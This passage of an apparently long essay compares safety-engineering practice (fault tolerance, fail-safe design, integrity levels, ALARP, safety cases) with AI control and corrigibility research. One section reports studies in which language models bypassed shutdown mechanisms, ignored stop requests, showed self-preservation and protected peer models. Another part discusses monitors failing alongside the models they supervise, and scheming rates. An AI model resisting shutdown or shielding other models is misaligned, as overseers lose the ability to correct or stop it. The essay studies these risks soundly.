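Dependability researchers had planned for hostile components long before work on AI control began. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues includes malicious faults such as logic bombs, which are pieces of code hidden in a program to do damage when a certain condition arises. A model that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to do harm would look much the same from outside. But the taxonomy attributes malice to the people who introduce a fault. If training unintentionally makes a model hostile, its developers have made an honest mistake, even though the model behaves as if someone had sabotaged it.

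In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described an even more general kind of fault, which they illustrated with generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors. A component with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different parts of the system. This can happen without malice. For example, one computer may read a weak electrical signal as a 0 while another reads it as a 1.

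Suppose three flight computers have to agree on a command, and computer A is faulty. It sends "climb" to B and "descend" to C. C then reports to B that A sent "descend". B can't tell which computer is faulty, because it would receive the same messages if A were working and C had misreported A's command. With a fourth computer, the working ones can outvote a single faulty one. In general, tolerating *m* faulty computers takes at least 3*m* + 1 in total, unless messages carry unforgeable signatures.

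Castro and Liskov applied this approach to attacks on computer networks in 1999. They assumed an attacker could coordinate all the faulty machines. They warned that the machines would fail independently under attack only if operators took precautions, such as giving them different software, passwords and administrators. Otherwise a single break-in could capture more machines than the method could tolerate.

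Like AI control, Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that an untrusted component may behave as badly as possible, but it works only if a large majority of the components are honest. Four copies of one language model do not provide that majority, because any hostile tendency would probably be present in all four. Different models may also have correlated errors. And the method only ensures that the honest components agree on a command, which could still be harmful.

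Dependability researchers kept the theory of hostile components separate from that of possibly perfect guards. Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked in the SRI laboratory that Rushby joined a year after their paper appeared. Rushby and Littlewood cite research on security monitors, but their model does not include a component that learns about its guard. Adding one would have shown that the product bound has limits and that the weaker bound, *p*<sub>B</sub>, still holds.

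AI control began with that missing assumption, but has made less use of the distinction between a guard that is usually right and one that might be perfect. In the control scenario that Mylius analysed, a weaker but trusted model looks for suspicious work. Researchers may have good reason to believe that this model won't plot against them, but it can still make mistakes, so *p*<sub>B</sub> remains close to 1. Simple, verified guards could enforce the properties that a small program can check, such as which files an agent may change or which machines it may contact. The AI monitor would then handle only the remaining cases, and developers could measure its misses and false alarms on them.

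Both fields arrived at the idea of using a trusted component to supervise a more capable, untrusted one. The resemblance alone is not evidence that one field borrowed from the other, since monitoring a component is an obvious response to distrusting it. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, clearly transfer the idea directly, applying guards from critical systems to AI.

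## Safe states, shutdown and corrigibility

A guard needs a safe state to switch the system to, and the obvious candidate is "off". Safety engineers ask which state does the least harm when something breaks and how to make sure the system reaches it, while alignment researchers have mostly asked whether a capable machine would let anyone switch it off.

### Failing safe and staying in operation

On many railways, a weak current runs through the rails to a relay that holds the signal at green. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, which releases the relay and turns the signal red. The same thing happens if the power supply fails or a wire comes loose. The designers picked a safe state, red, and arranged for the most likely failures to lead to it, which is *fail-safe* design. If they had used the current to turn the signal red, the system would have worked equally well while intact, but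 a broken wire could have left the signal green with a train on the track.

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by shutting down, so its designers make essential equipment *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a fault. Some automatic landing systems can finish a landing after any single failure near the ground. Simpler ones disconnect after a failure without disturbing the flight path, which is safe only if a pilot is ready to take over.

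An *interlock* blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open. A *watchdog timer* detects when a program hangs. The program has to reset the timer every fraction of a second, and if it stops, the timer restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state. A badly designed watchdog can miss a hang, because one small routine may keep resetting the timer while the rest of the program is stuck.

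### Why engineers separate protection from control

A chemical plant typically has a control system that keeps the temperature at the level the operators set, and a protection system that shuts the plant down if the temperature becomes dangerous. If both rely on one sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the control system will overheat the vessel and the protection system will not shut the plant down. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in ten years. If one in ten of those failures also disables the protection system, accidents will happen at least once a century on average, however reliable the protection system is otherwise.

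This is the main reason standards such as IEC 61508 call for keeping the two apart. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, lists physical separation, diverse technology and independent utilities among the defences against such shared failures. Separation also saves work. According to Omron, which makes automation equipment, IEC 61508 lets engineers treat a control system as ordinary equipment if they assume that it fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours, demonstrate that it does no worse than they assumed, identify its foreseeable dangerous failures, and keep it separate. They can then concentrate the expensive scrutiny on a small protection system.

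The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It relied on software for checks that an earlier model had also made with hardware interlocks. The earlier model had some of the same software faults, but its interlocks kept them from hurting anyone.

Safety systems can be separated from control systems to different degrees. According to the 61508 Association (2023), older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, but integrated designs are increasingly common and rely on techniques such as diverse hardware and software. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts that most nuclear facilities that do not generate power can be safe enough without separating the reactor's shutdown system from its control system.

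Engineers of such systems seldom model a component as having reasons to prevent its own shutdown. A faulty temperature controller may overheat a vessel, but it will not try to disconnect the shutdown relay or persuade the operator not to press the stop button.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) start from the argument that even an agent with no survival instinct can achieve more of almost any objective by staying switched on. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure people can also correct any new systems it builds.

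"Corrigibility" describes a simple version of the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent pursues its normal objective unless the button is pressed, in which case it is rewarded for shutting down. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent. If shutdown is worth 3, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

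*Utility indifference* is an attempt to balance the two. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the normal objective, *U*<sub>S</sub> the shutdown objective and *a* the agent's first action. On shutdown, the agent receives an adjustment of

E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed, *a*],

which makes the two cases equally valuable in expectation. The agent then shuts down when told to. But until then it plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to give the machinery it builds a working stop command.

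The agent can also exploit the adjustment. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The adjustment raises the value with a press to 10 as well, so the agent prefers to build the arm.

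Soares and colleagues reject simply adding a penalty for each kind of resistance, since a clever agent would search for behaviour that the penalties do not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Many safety engineers would want the penalties anyway, as defence in depth. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) finds that researchers have made little progress since 2015 in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. Such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, though the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

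### Learning from interruptions

A learning system can learn by trial and error to resist shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, someone switches the robot off and carries it inside. If that happens on half its trips, the average trip earns only 0.5, which is less than sorting earns, so the interruptions may unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors.

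Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as though no one will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. After an action with reward *r* that leads to state *s*′, a method called Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's value towards

*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where γ discounts future rewards and *Q* is the estimated value of each possible next action. The rule uses the best next action, even if a person forces the agent to do something else, so the interruption leaves no lasting bias. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including a forced stop, and can therefore learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action that the agent would have chosen for itself.

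The proofs require that interruptions sometimes fail early on so that the agent can still explore, but their success rate can approach 100 percent over time. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include most reinforcement learning for today's language models.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an incentive for a machine to leave its off switch alone. Their machine tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

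Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an informed human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

The machine gains 6 by deferring to the human instead of switching itself off, its next best option, because the human's decision gives it useful information.

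If the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it has no incentive to defer. Any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake then makes bypassing the human the better choice. For an uncertain machine, deferring can still be the best choice even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is positive as long as *e* is below about 43 percent. Above that, the machine switches itself off, since acting has a negative expected value. A more confident machine stops deferring at a lower error rate, and it then bypasses the human instead of switching itself off.

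| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an informed human | Human error rate at which the machine stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43%, then switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18%, then acts |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2%, then acts |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Any errors at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tension using a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Sometimes the machine ought to ignore the human. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

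The incentive also depends on what the machine is uncertain about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' errors in the set of possible rewards can remove the incentive. In the example above, if they leave out the possibility that the action is worth −20, the machine will be certain that the action is good. Carey therefore wants researchers to consider systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. An engineer would similarly avoid a shutdown system that works only if the controller's model of the plant is correct.

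Deliberately making the machine more uncertain makes it less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a similar problem with a proposal to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. In a simple grid game, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a longer one in which it could collect more coins. The loss from sometimes choosing the short game grows without limit as the longer game becomes more rewarding. Fail-safe signals also have a drawback, since every broken wire delays trains.

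### When switching off does harm

In the off-switch game, "off" has a value of zero. Only the differences between options matter, but the zero is easy to misread as meaning that shutdown does no harm. Suppose the machine dispatches ambulances, and switching it off is worth −30. Even the bad action, at −20, is then better than off. An informed human would never press the switch, so deferring is worth −2, the same as acting, and the machine has no incentive to defer. If the human might press the switch by mistake, the machine does better by bypassing the human.

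If a simple backup system can take over, so that switching off is worth only −1, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, and the incentive to defer returns. In this model, a good fallback therefore limits the damage of a shutdown and also gives the machine a reason to leave the switch alone.

The alignment researchers knew that shutdown could be dangerous but mostly set the problem aside. Soares and colleagues assume that programmers can specify a safe shutdown, though they call this assumption unrealistic. An AI system that suddenly stops controlling heavy machinery on a building site could endanger the people nearby, but a system that first has to dismantle its work would stay active for hours or days. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an agent should prepare for an interruption it knows about in advance, but say this may require a completely different solution.

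Engineers of fail-operational systems routinely work out who or what takes over, how quickly, and what happens to half-finished work. The three papers cite nothing from that field and draw mainly on decision theory, economics and machine learning, so these researchers probably arrived at the shutdown problem independently.

### Whether current models comply

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested 13 models on a simple task, with a shutdown mechanism that they could tamper with. In Thorstad's account, the models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown mechanism 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero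 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour to unclear instructions. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it resisted shutdown in a misguided effort to finish what it treated as the main task. The resistance vanished once the prompt gave shutdown priority. The two teams disagree less than it may seem, since neither thinks the behaviour comes from a general wish to survive. The cause matters for choosing a fix, but whatever the cause, a shutdown switch that works only when the prompt is carefully worded is poor protection in an emergency.

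In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of coding work and let models check whether each request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the average rate of non-compliance was between 0.8 and 3.6 percent, depending on the dataset. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. When the models could not verify requests, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 percent and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent.

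Ignoring unverified stop requests can be sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. Designers of guards face the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Authentication eases the trade-off but does not remove it, because some models kept working even after verifying the request, often to finish their task. The tests also cover only compliance with a stop request, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

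In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates. They had 15 models make decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and found self-preservation in 26.4 percent of episodes, with rates ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of their scenarios combine several pressures to resist, such as permanent deletion and a lack of monitoring, so the figures are not estimates of how often models resist in ordinary use.

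One comparison shows why shutdown needs careful design. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10 percent of episodes, and in 54 percent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An engineer might well blame the shutdown procedure, which should have included a backup.

Thorstad doubts that such evidence supports fears of catastrophe. In June 2026, he objected that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He also finds the theoretical argument incomplete. Staying on may help an agent achieve many goals, but the agent may also care about what people want, and an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful. The two later studies weaken his single-task objection, since they found resistance in many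 settings and several models, but they do not show that a model would resist when continuing would be catastrophic.

Zhang and colleagues' results also give some support to the railway engineers' approach. When the agent had to carry out the step that would remove or restrict it, agents resisted in 30 percent of episodes, and self-preservation blocked the step in about 24 percent. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent intervened, agents resisted slightly more often, in 35 percent of episodes, but fewer than half of those attempts succeeded.

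Using one model to shut down another may be less reliable. In experiments by University of California researchers, models acted to protect other models, which the researchers call "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent might have to shut down its own subagent or another copy of the same model. When agents resisted, they intervened directly in 70 percent of cases, for example by cancelling the shutdown. A monitor with this tendency could fail at the same time and for the same reason as the model it supervises.

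## Integrity levels and capability thresholds

In safety engineering, an *integrity level* is a graded target for how reliably a safety function must work. A shutdown system that works nine times out of ten may be good enough for a machine that could bruise a hand, but a machine that could poison a town needs a higher level. Frontier AI developers also use levels, but theirs depend mostly on what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer commits to apply stronger safeguards.

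### From hazard to integrity level

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the strictest. It describes several methods for choosing a level but doesn't require any particular one. To follow the basic reasoning with numbers, suppose that a pressurised vessel in a chemical plant could burst and kill a worker who happens to be beside it.

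1. *Risk without protection.* Engineers estimate the risk with the ordinary control system but no safety system. If the pressure gets out of control once in ten years, and the worker is beside the vessel a fifth of the time, the worker's risk of death is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year.
2. *Tolerable risk.* The company decides how much risk it will accept for the most exposed worker from all hazards together, say 1 in 10,000 a year. It allots a tenth of this, 1 in 100,000, to the vessel.
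3. *Necessary risk reduction.* The ratio of the two risks is 0.02 / 0.00001 = 2,000.
4. *Level.* The safety system may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of failure on demand of 0.0005. This falls in the band for SIL 3.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
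| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The last column applies to systems that have to act more than once a year. Its figures are 10,000 times smaller because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

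Other protections count towards the reduction. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, and the valve shares no failures with the electronic system, the electronic system has to contribute only a factor of 20, so SIL 1 is enough. IEC sets the lowest target failure rate for a single electronic safety system at one in 100,000 demands, so a plant that needs a larger reduction must add other protections or reduce the hazard itself.

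Engineers then calculate whether a design can meet its target. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a system with three pressure sensors, a computer, and two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. The failure rates of the parts give a risk reduction factor of 777. Roughly three-quarters of the estimated failure probability comes from the assumption that one valve failure in ten disables both valves. Correcting for shared failures among the sensors and for annual tests that miss some faults lowers the factor to 295. This is still SIL 2, so the design would not be good enough for the vessel in the example. The computer contributes less than 0.2 percent of the original failure probability, but the calculation covers only random hardware failures, not software faults.

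### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, even if they already meet a numerical target. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, an employer could refuse to spend £1 million to save five people from bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

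There is also an upper limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. Risktec, a risk consultancy, says a risk below one in a million is usually considered "broadly acceptable". A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

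HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefits before becoming grossly disproportionate. Suppose another safety measure would halve the vessel's remaining risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for 20 years. It would prevent 0.0001 deaths on average, worth £165, so the company could refuse to spend more than £1,650. If the same accident would kill 150 people, the limit would be about £250,000. HSE treats such calculations as one consideration among several. In most cases, its inspectors compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice. For a new technology that has none, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice from first principles.

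The company that creates a risk decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it, but its decision is not final. Under the chemical-site guidance, an operator had to explain what more it could do and why it had not done so, and a team from HSE judged the answers. The limits on tolerable risk are political. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the British approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety, and note that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. They also cite a judgment that the tolerable risk of death from self-driving vehicles is a hundredth of that from accidents caused by human drivers.

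### Criticisms of integrity levels for software

IEC accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of failures from design faults, which include all software faults. For software, an integrity level therefore determines how rigorously programmers have to work. If they meet all the requirements for that level, the standard lets them claim that they have also met the numerical target.

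Critics have objected to this step for decades. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, warns against inferring that a product is SIL 2 just because the customer asked for SIL 2 and the supplier followed the SIL 2 process. Following the process gives some grounds for confidence, but usually not enough to show that the product meets the target. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, finds no technical basis for the link between the recommended methods and the failure rates. For instance, larger programs tend to have more faults, so the same methods cannot produce the same failure rate in a small program and a huge one.

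Bishop checked this against a real project of 200,000 lines whose developers had followed a process for SIL 1. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. If *N* faults remain after testing for a time *T* under realistic conditions, and programmers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure, a theorem puts the failure rate at no more than

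*N* / (*eT*),

where *e* is about 2.718. With 1,060 hours of final testing, the bound allowed a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without one, so the bound may have been pessimistic, but those hours fall far short of showing that it met the target. It was safe enough for its purpose only because other protections limited the effects of its failures.

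Evidence from railways is more encouraging but inconclusive. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) counted about 710 million operating hours for signalling and train-control equipment rated at SIL 4, with no known accident caused by its unsafe failure. Pessimistically assuming one accident gives a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. But an integrity level limits unsafe failures, most of which do not cause accidents. Short used British data on trains that passed red signals to estimate that there might be 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures for each accident, which puts the failure rate in the SIL 2 band. This estimate is high partly because the recorded hours are incomplete, so it does not show that the equipment fails that often. When he added guessed hours for equipment he could not count, the rate fell to the edge of the SIL 4 band.

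Redmill adds that integrity levels are hard to reconcile with ALARP. Engineers need to know the level before they design a system, but they cannot tell what is reasonably practicable until they have compared designs and costs. Integrity levels also cover little besides reliability. He describes an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to return to service. A target for the failure rate alone would not have prevented this.

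### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as potential counterparts to integrity levels. Writing from a safety engineering perspective, they suggest that AI developers could benefit from industry standards like those behind integrity levels.

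The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how such a scheme works. OpenAI tracks whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if, for example, it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

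When Anthropic introduced its levels in 2023, it said it had modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. This suggests that capability thresholds were not borrowed from IEC 61508. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

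| | Safety integrity level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A protection | An AI model |
| Basis | Ratio of unprotected to tolerable risk | What the model can do |
| Consequence | A target failure rate and more rigorous development | Stronger safeguards, usually with no target failure rate |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The company, subject to law and regulators | Mainly the company's leaders |

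In the vessel example, a capability threshold would belong to the first step, because crossing it suggests that the risk without protection has become serious. Without a tolerable risk to compare this risk with, a developer can't work out the necessary reduction and has to judge in some other way whether its safeguards are sufficient.

An older scheme for cars is a closer match to AI capability thresholds. In 1994, the British motor industry published guidelines that set integrity levels by how hard a vehicle would be to control after a failure. A failure that merely distracted the driver called for level 1, and one that left the car uncontrollable called for level 4. According to Redmill, the guidelines described acceptable failure rates in words such as "remote" and "extremely improbable" because nobody could measure very low software failure rates with confidence. Like AI capability thresholds,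 the levels graded a danger without a numerical calculation of risk. But the level determined how carefully engineers should build the system itself, whereas AI developers often add safeguards to a model they have already trained.

Feakins and colleagues give one example of an AI safeguard with a measured effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. A more than tenfold reduction would be enough for SIL 1. But the comparison is generous, because the figures come from tests that a model might recognise as tests, and nobody has said what rate of scheming would be tolerable in use.

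### Proposals for numerical risk thresholds

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers first state how much risk they will tolerate, preferably as a probability of a given amount of harm, and then translate this into pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model reached a certain score on a test of hacking ability, for example, its safeguards would have to meet a matching standard. This would restore much of the logic of an integrity level. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that AI safety frameworks do not explain in enough detail which risks are tolerable and to whom.

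The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon, and that one in 1,000 would succeed with its full help. Without safeguards, there would be one attack a year. If society would tolerate one attack in 10,000 years, the safeguards can fail on at most one attempt in 10,000. But if only one person in 100,000 would succeed, the safeguards can fail on one attempt in 100. Both success rates are invented, and developers have little data for choosing between them.

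Attackers also make the idea of failure on demand less useful because they can keep rewording a request until a safeguard misses it, whereas faults in a pressure vessel do not adapt to its safety system. An engineer would have to count one attacker's whole campaign as a single demand, and then estimate how persistent and skilful attackers are.

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk. Engineers usually set a separate tolerable frequency for each number of deaths. On a graph with logarithmic scales, these limits normally form a straight line, which is steeper if society is especially averse to large disasters. Suppose the limit for an accident that kills 100 people is once in 10,000 years, and the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number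 of deaths. The limit would then be once in a million years for 10,000 deaths and once in 800 billion years for eight billion deaths. No developer could show that a model meets that last limit, even though it is finite.

Feakins and colleagues would use the ALARP principle and a detailed assessment of each context instead. This avoids the infinite risk, but someone still has to judge which sacrifices are grossly disproportionate when the possible harm is so large. HSE offers some guidance, since under uncertainty it may give more weight to how bad an outcome would be than to how likely it is. Capability thresholds also rely less on likelihood, because a developer can more easily test whether a model is able to help with a weapon than predict how often someone will use it to build one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend using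 risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on those thresholds.

Rough estimates can still be useful for this purpose. In the weapons example, they show that a safeguard which fails on one attempt in ten would be inadequate under either assumption. They also show which unknown number matters most, so researchers can try to estimate it more precisely.

### American commitments and European rules

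Until recently, American developers mostly set and checked their own thresholds. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

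Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules. But Redmill's warning applies to audits too, because a company can follow every procedure and still have safeguards that fail too often. To judge the safeguards, auditors would need a standard for how well those safeguards have to work.

The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Training computation is easier to measure than capability but is a weaker indicator of danger. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act sets no tolerable probability of catastrophe. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers define measurable risk tiers based on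 capabilities and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may also include estimates of the risk itself in the tiers.

The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are closer to traditional safety law. They require providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which sounds stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost. Providers must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, and for most of these systems they can do the required assessment themselves before putting the product on the market. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules.

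## Safety cases in industry and in frontier AI

Even when a developer knows how well a safeguard has to work, someone must explain why the finished system is safe enough to use. In many British industries, the company responsible for the system does this in a safety case. AI researchers openly borrowed the idea and cite British standards for it, but safety engineers question how much of the method they adopted along with the name. Safety engineers have also argued for years about whether safety cases make anyone safer.

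### From accident inquiries to assurance cases

Regulators used to rely mostly on design rules, but a company could follow every rule and still overlook a hazard the rules did not cover. Under a safety case regime, the company must look for hazards itself and persuade a regulator that it has them under control.

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the 1950s in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, while Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction in Britain to 1965. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and 1992 regulations made them compulsory. According to the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*, the oil, nuclear and rail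 industries developed safety cases after inquiries showed that compliance with standards was not enough. In 1997, a revised defence standard became the first to explicitly require a safety case for software, according to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from the consultancy Adelard.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the requirement for an explicit argument to the 1970s. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and Adelard gave the argument a standard structure, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work on informal reasoning. The same structure can support a claim about security or another property, so engineers also use the broader term *assurance case*.

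### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement about the system that can be true or false. *Evidence* is something people can inspect, such as a test result or a design record. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, justifies the claim above it.

Suppose engineers want to rely on tests of a reactor's protection software. They might claim that the testing was sound because the test oracle classifies results correctly, the testers followed a proper procedure, and the program they tested is the one that will run in the reactor. They need evidence for each of these claims, and they have to explain why the three together show that the testing was sound.

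*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument as a tree. Rectangles hold the claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold the strategies for breaking a goal into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom point to the evidence. Other symbols record the context and the assumptions. A rival notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, has much the same parts under different names. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 figures indicating that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

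### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby designed *Assurance 2.0* to counter this *confirmation bias* while a team is still writing its safety case, rather than leave that to outside reviewers, who usually get involved late.

They want every step to be deductive where possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. The three claims about reactor software do not meet this standard, because something else might have spoiled the tests. The engineers would have to add a *side claim* that nothing else could have spoiled them, and support it with an analysis of what can go wrong in testing. If they can't, they have to mark the gap in the argument.

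Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the engineers checked their test oracle thoroughly, but on the previous version of the software, and some requirements have changed since. The old check would have gone just as well whether or not the oracle can handle the new requirements, so it is worthless as evidence about them. One measure of the weight of evidence *e* for a claim *c* is

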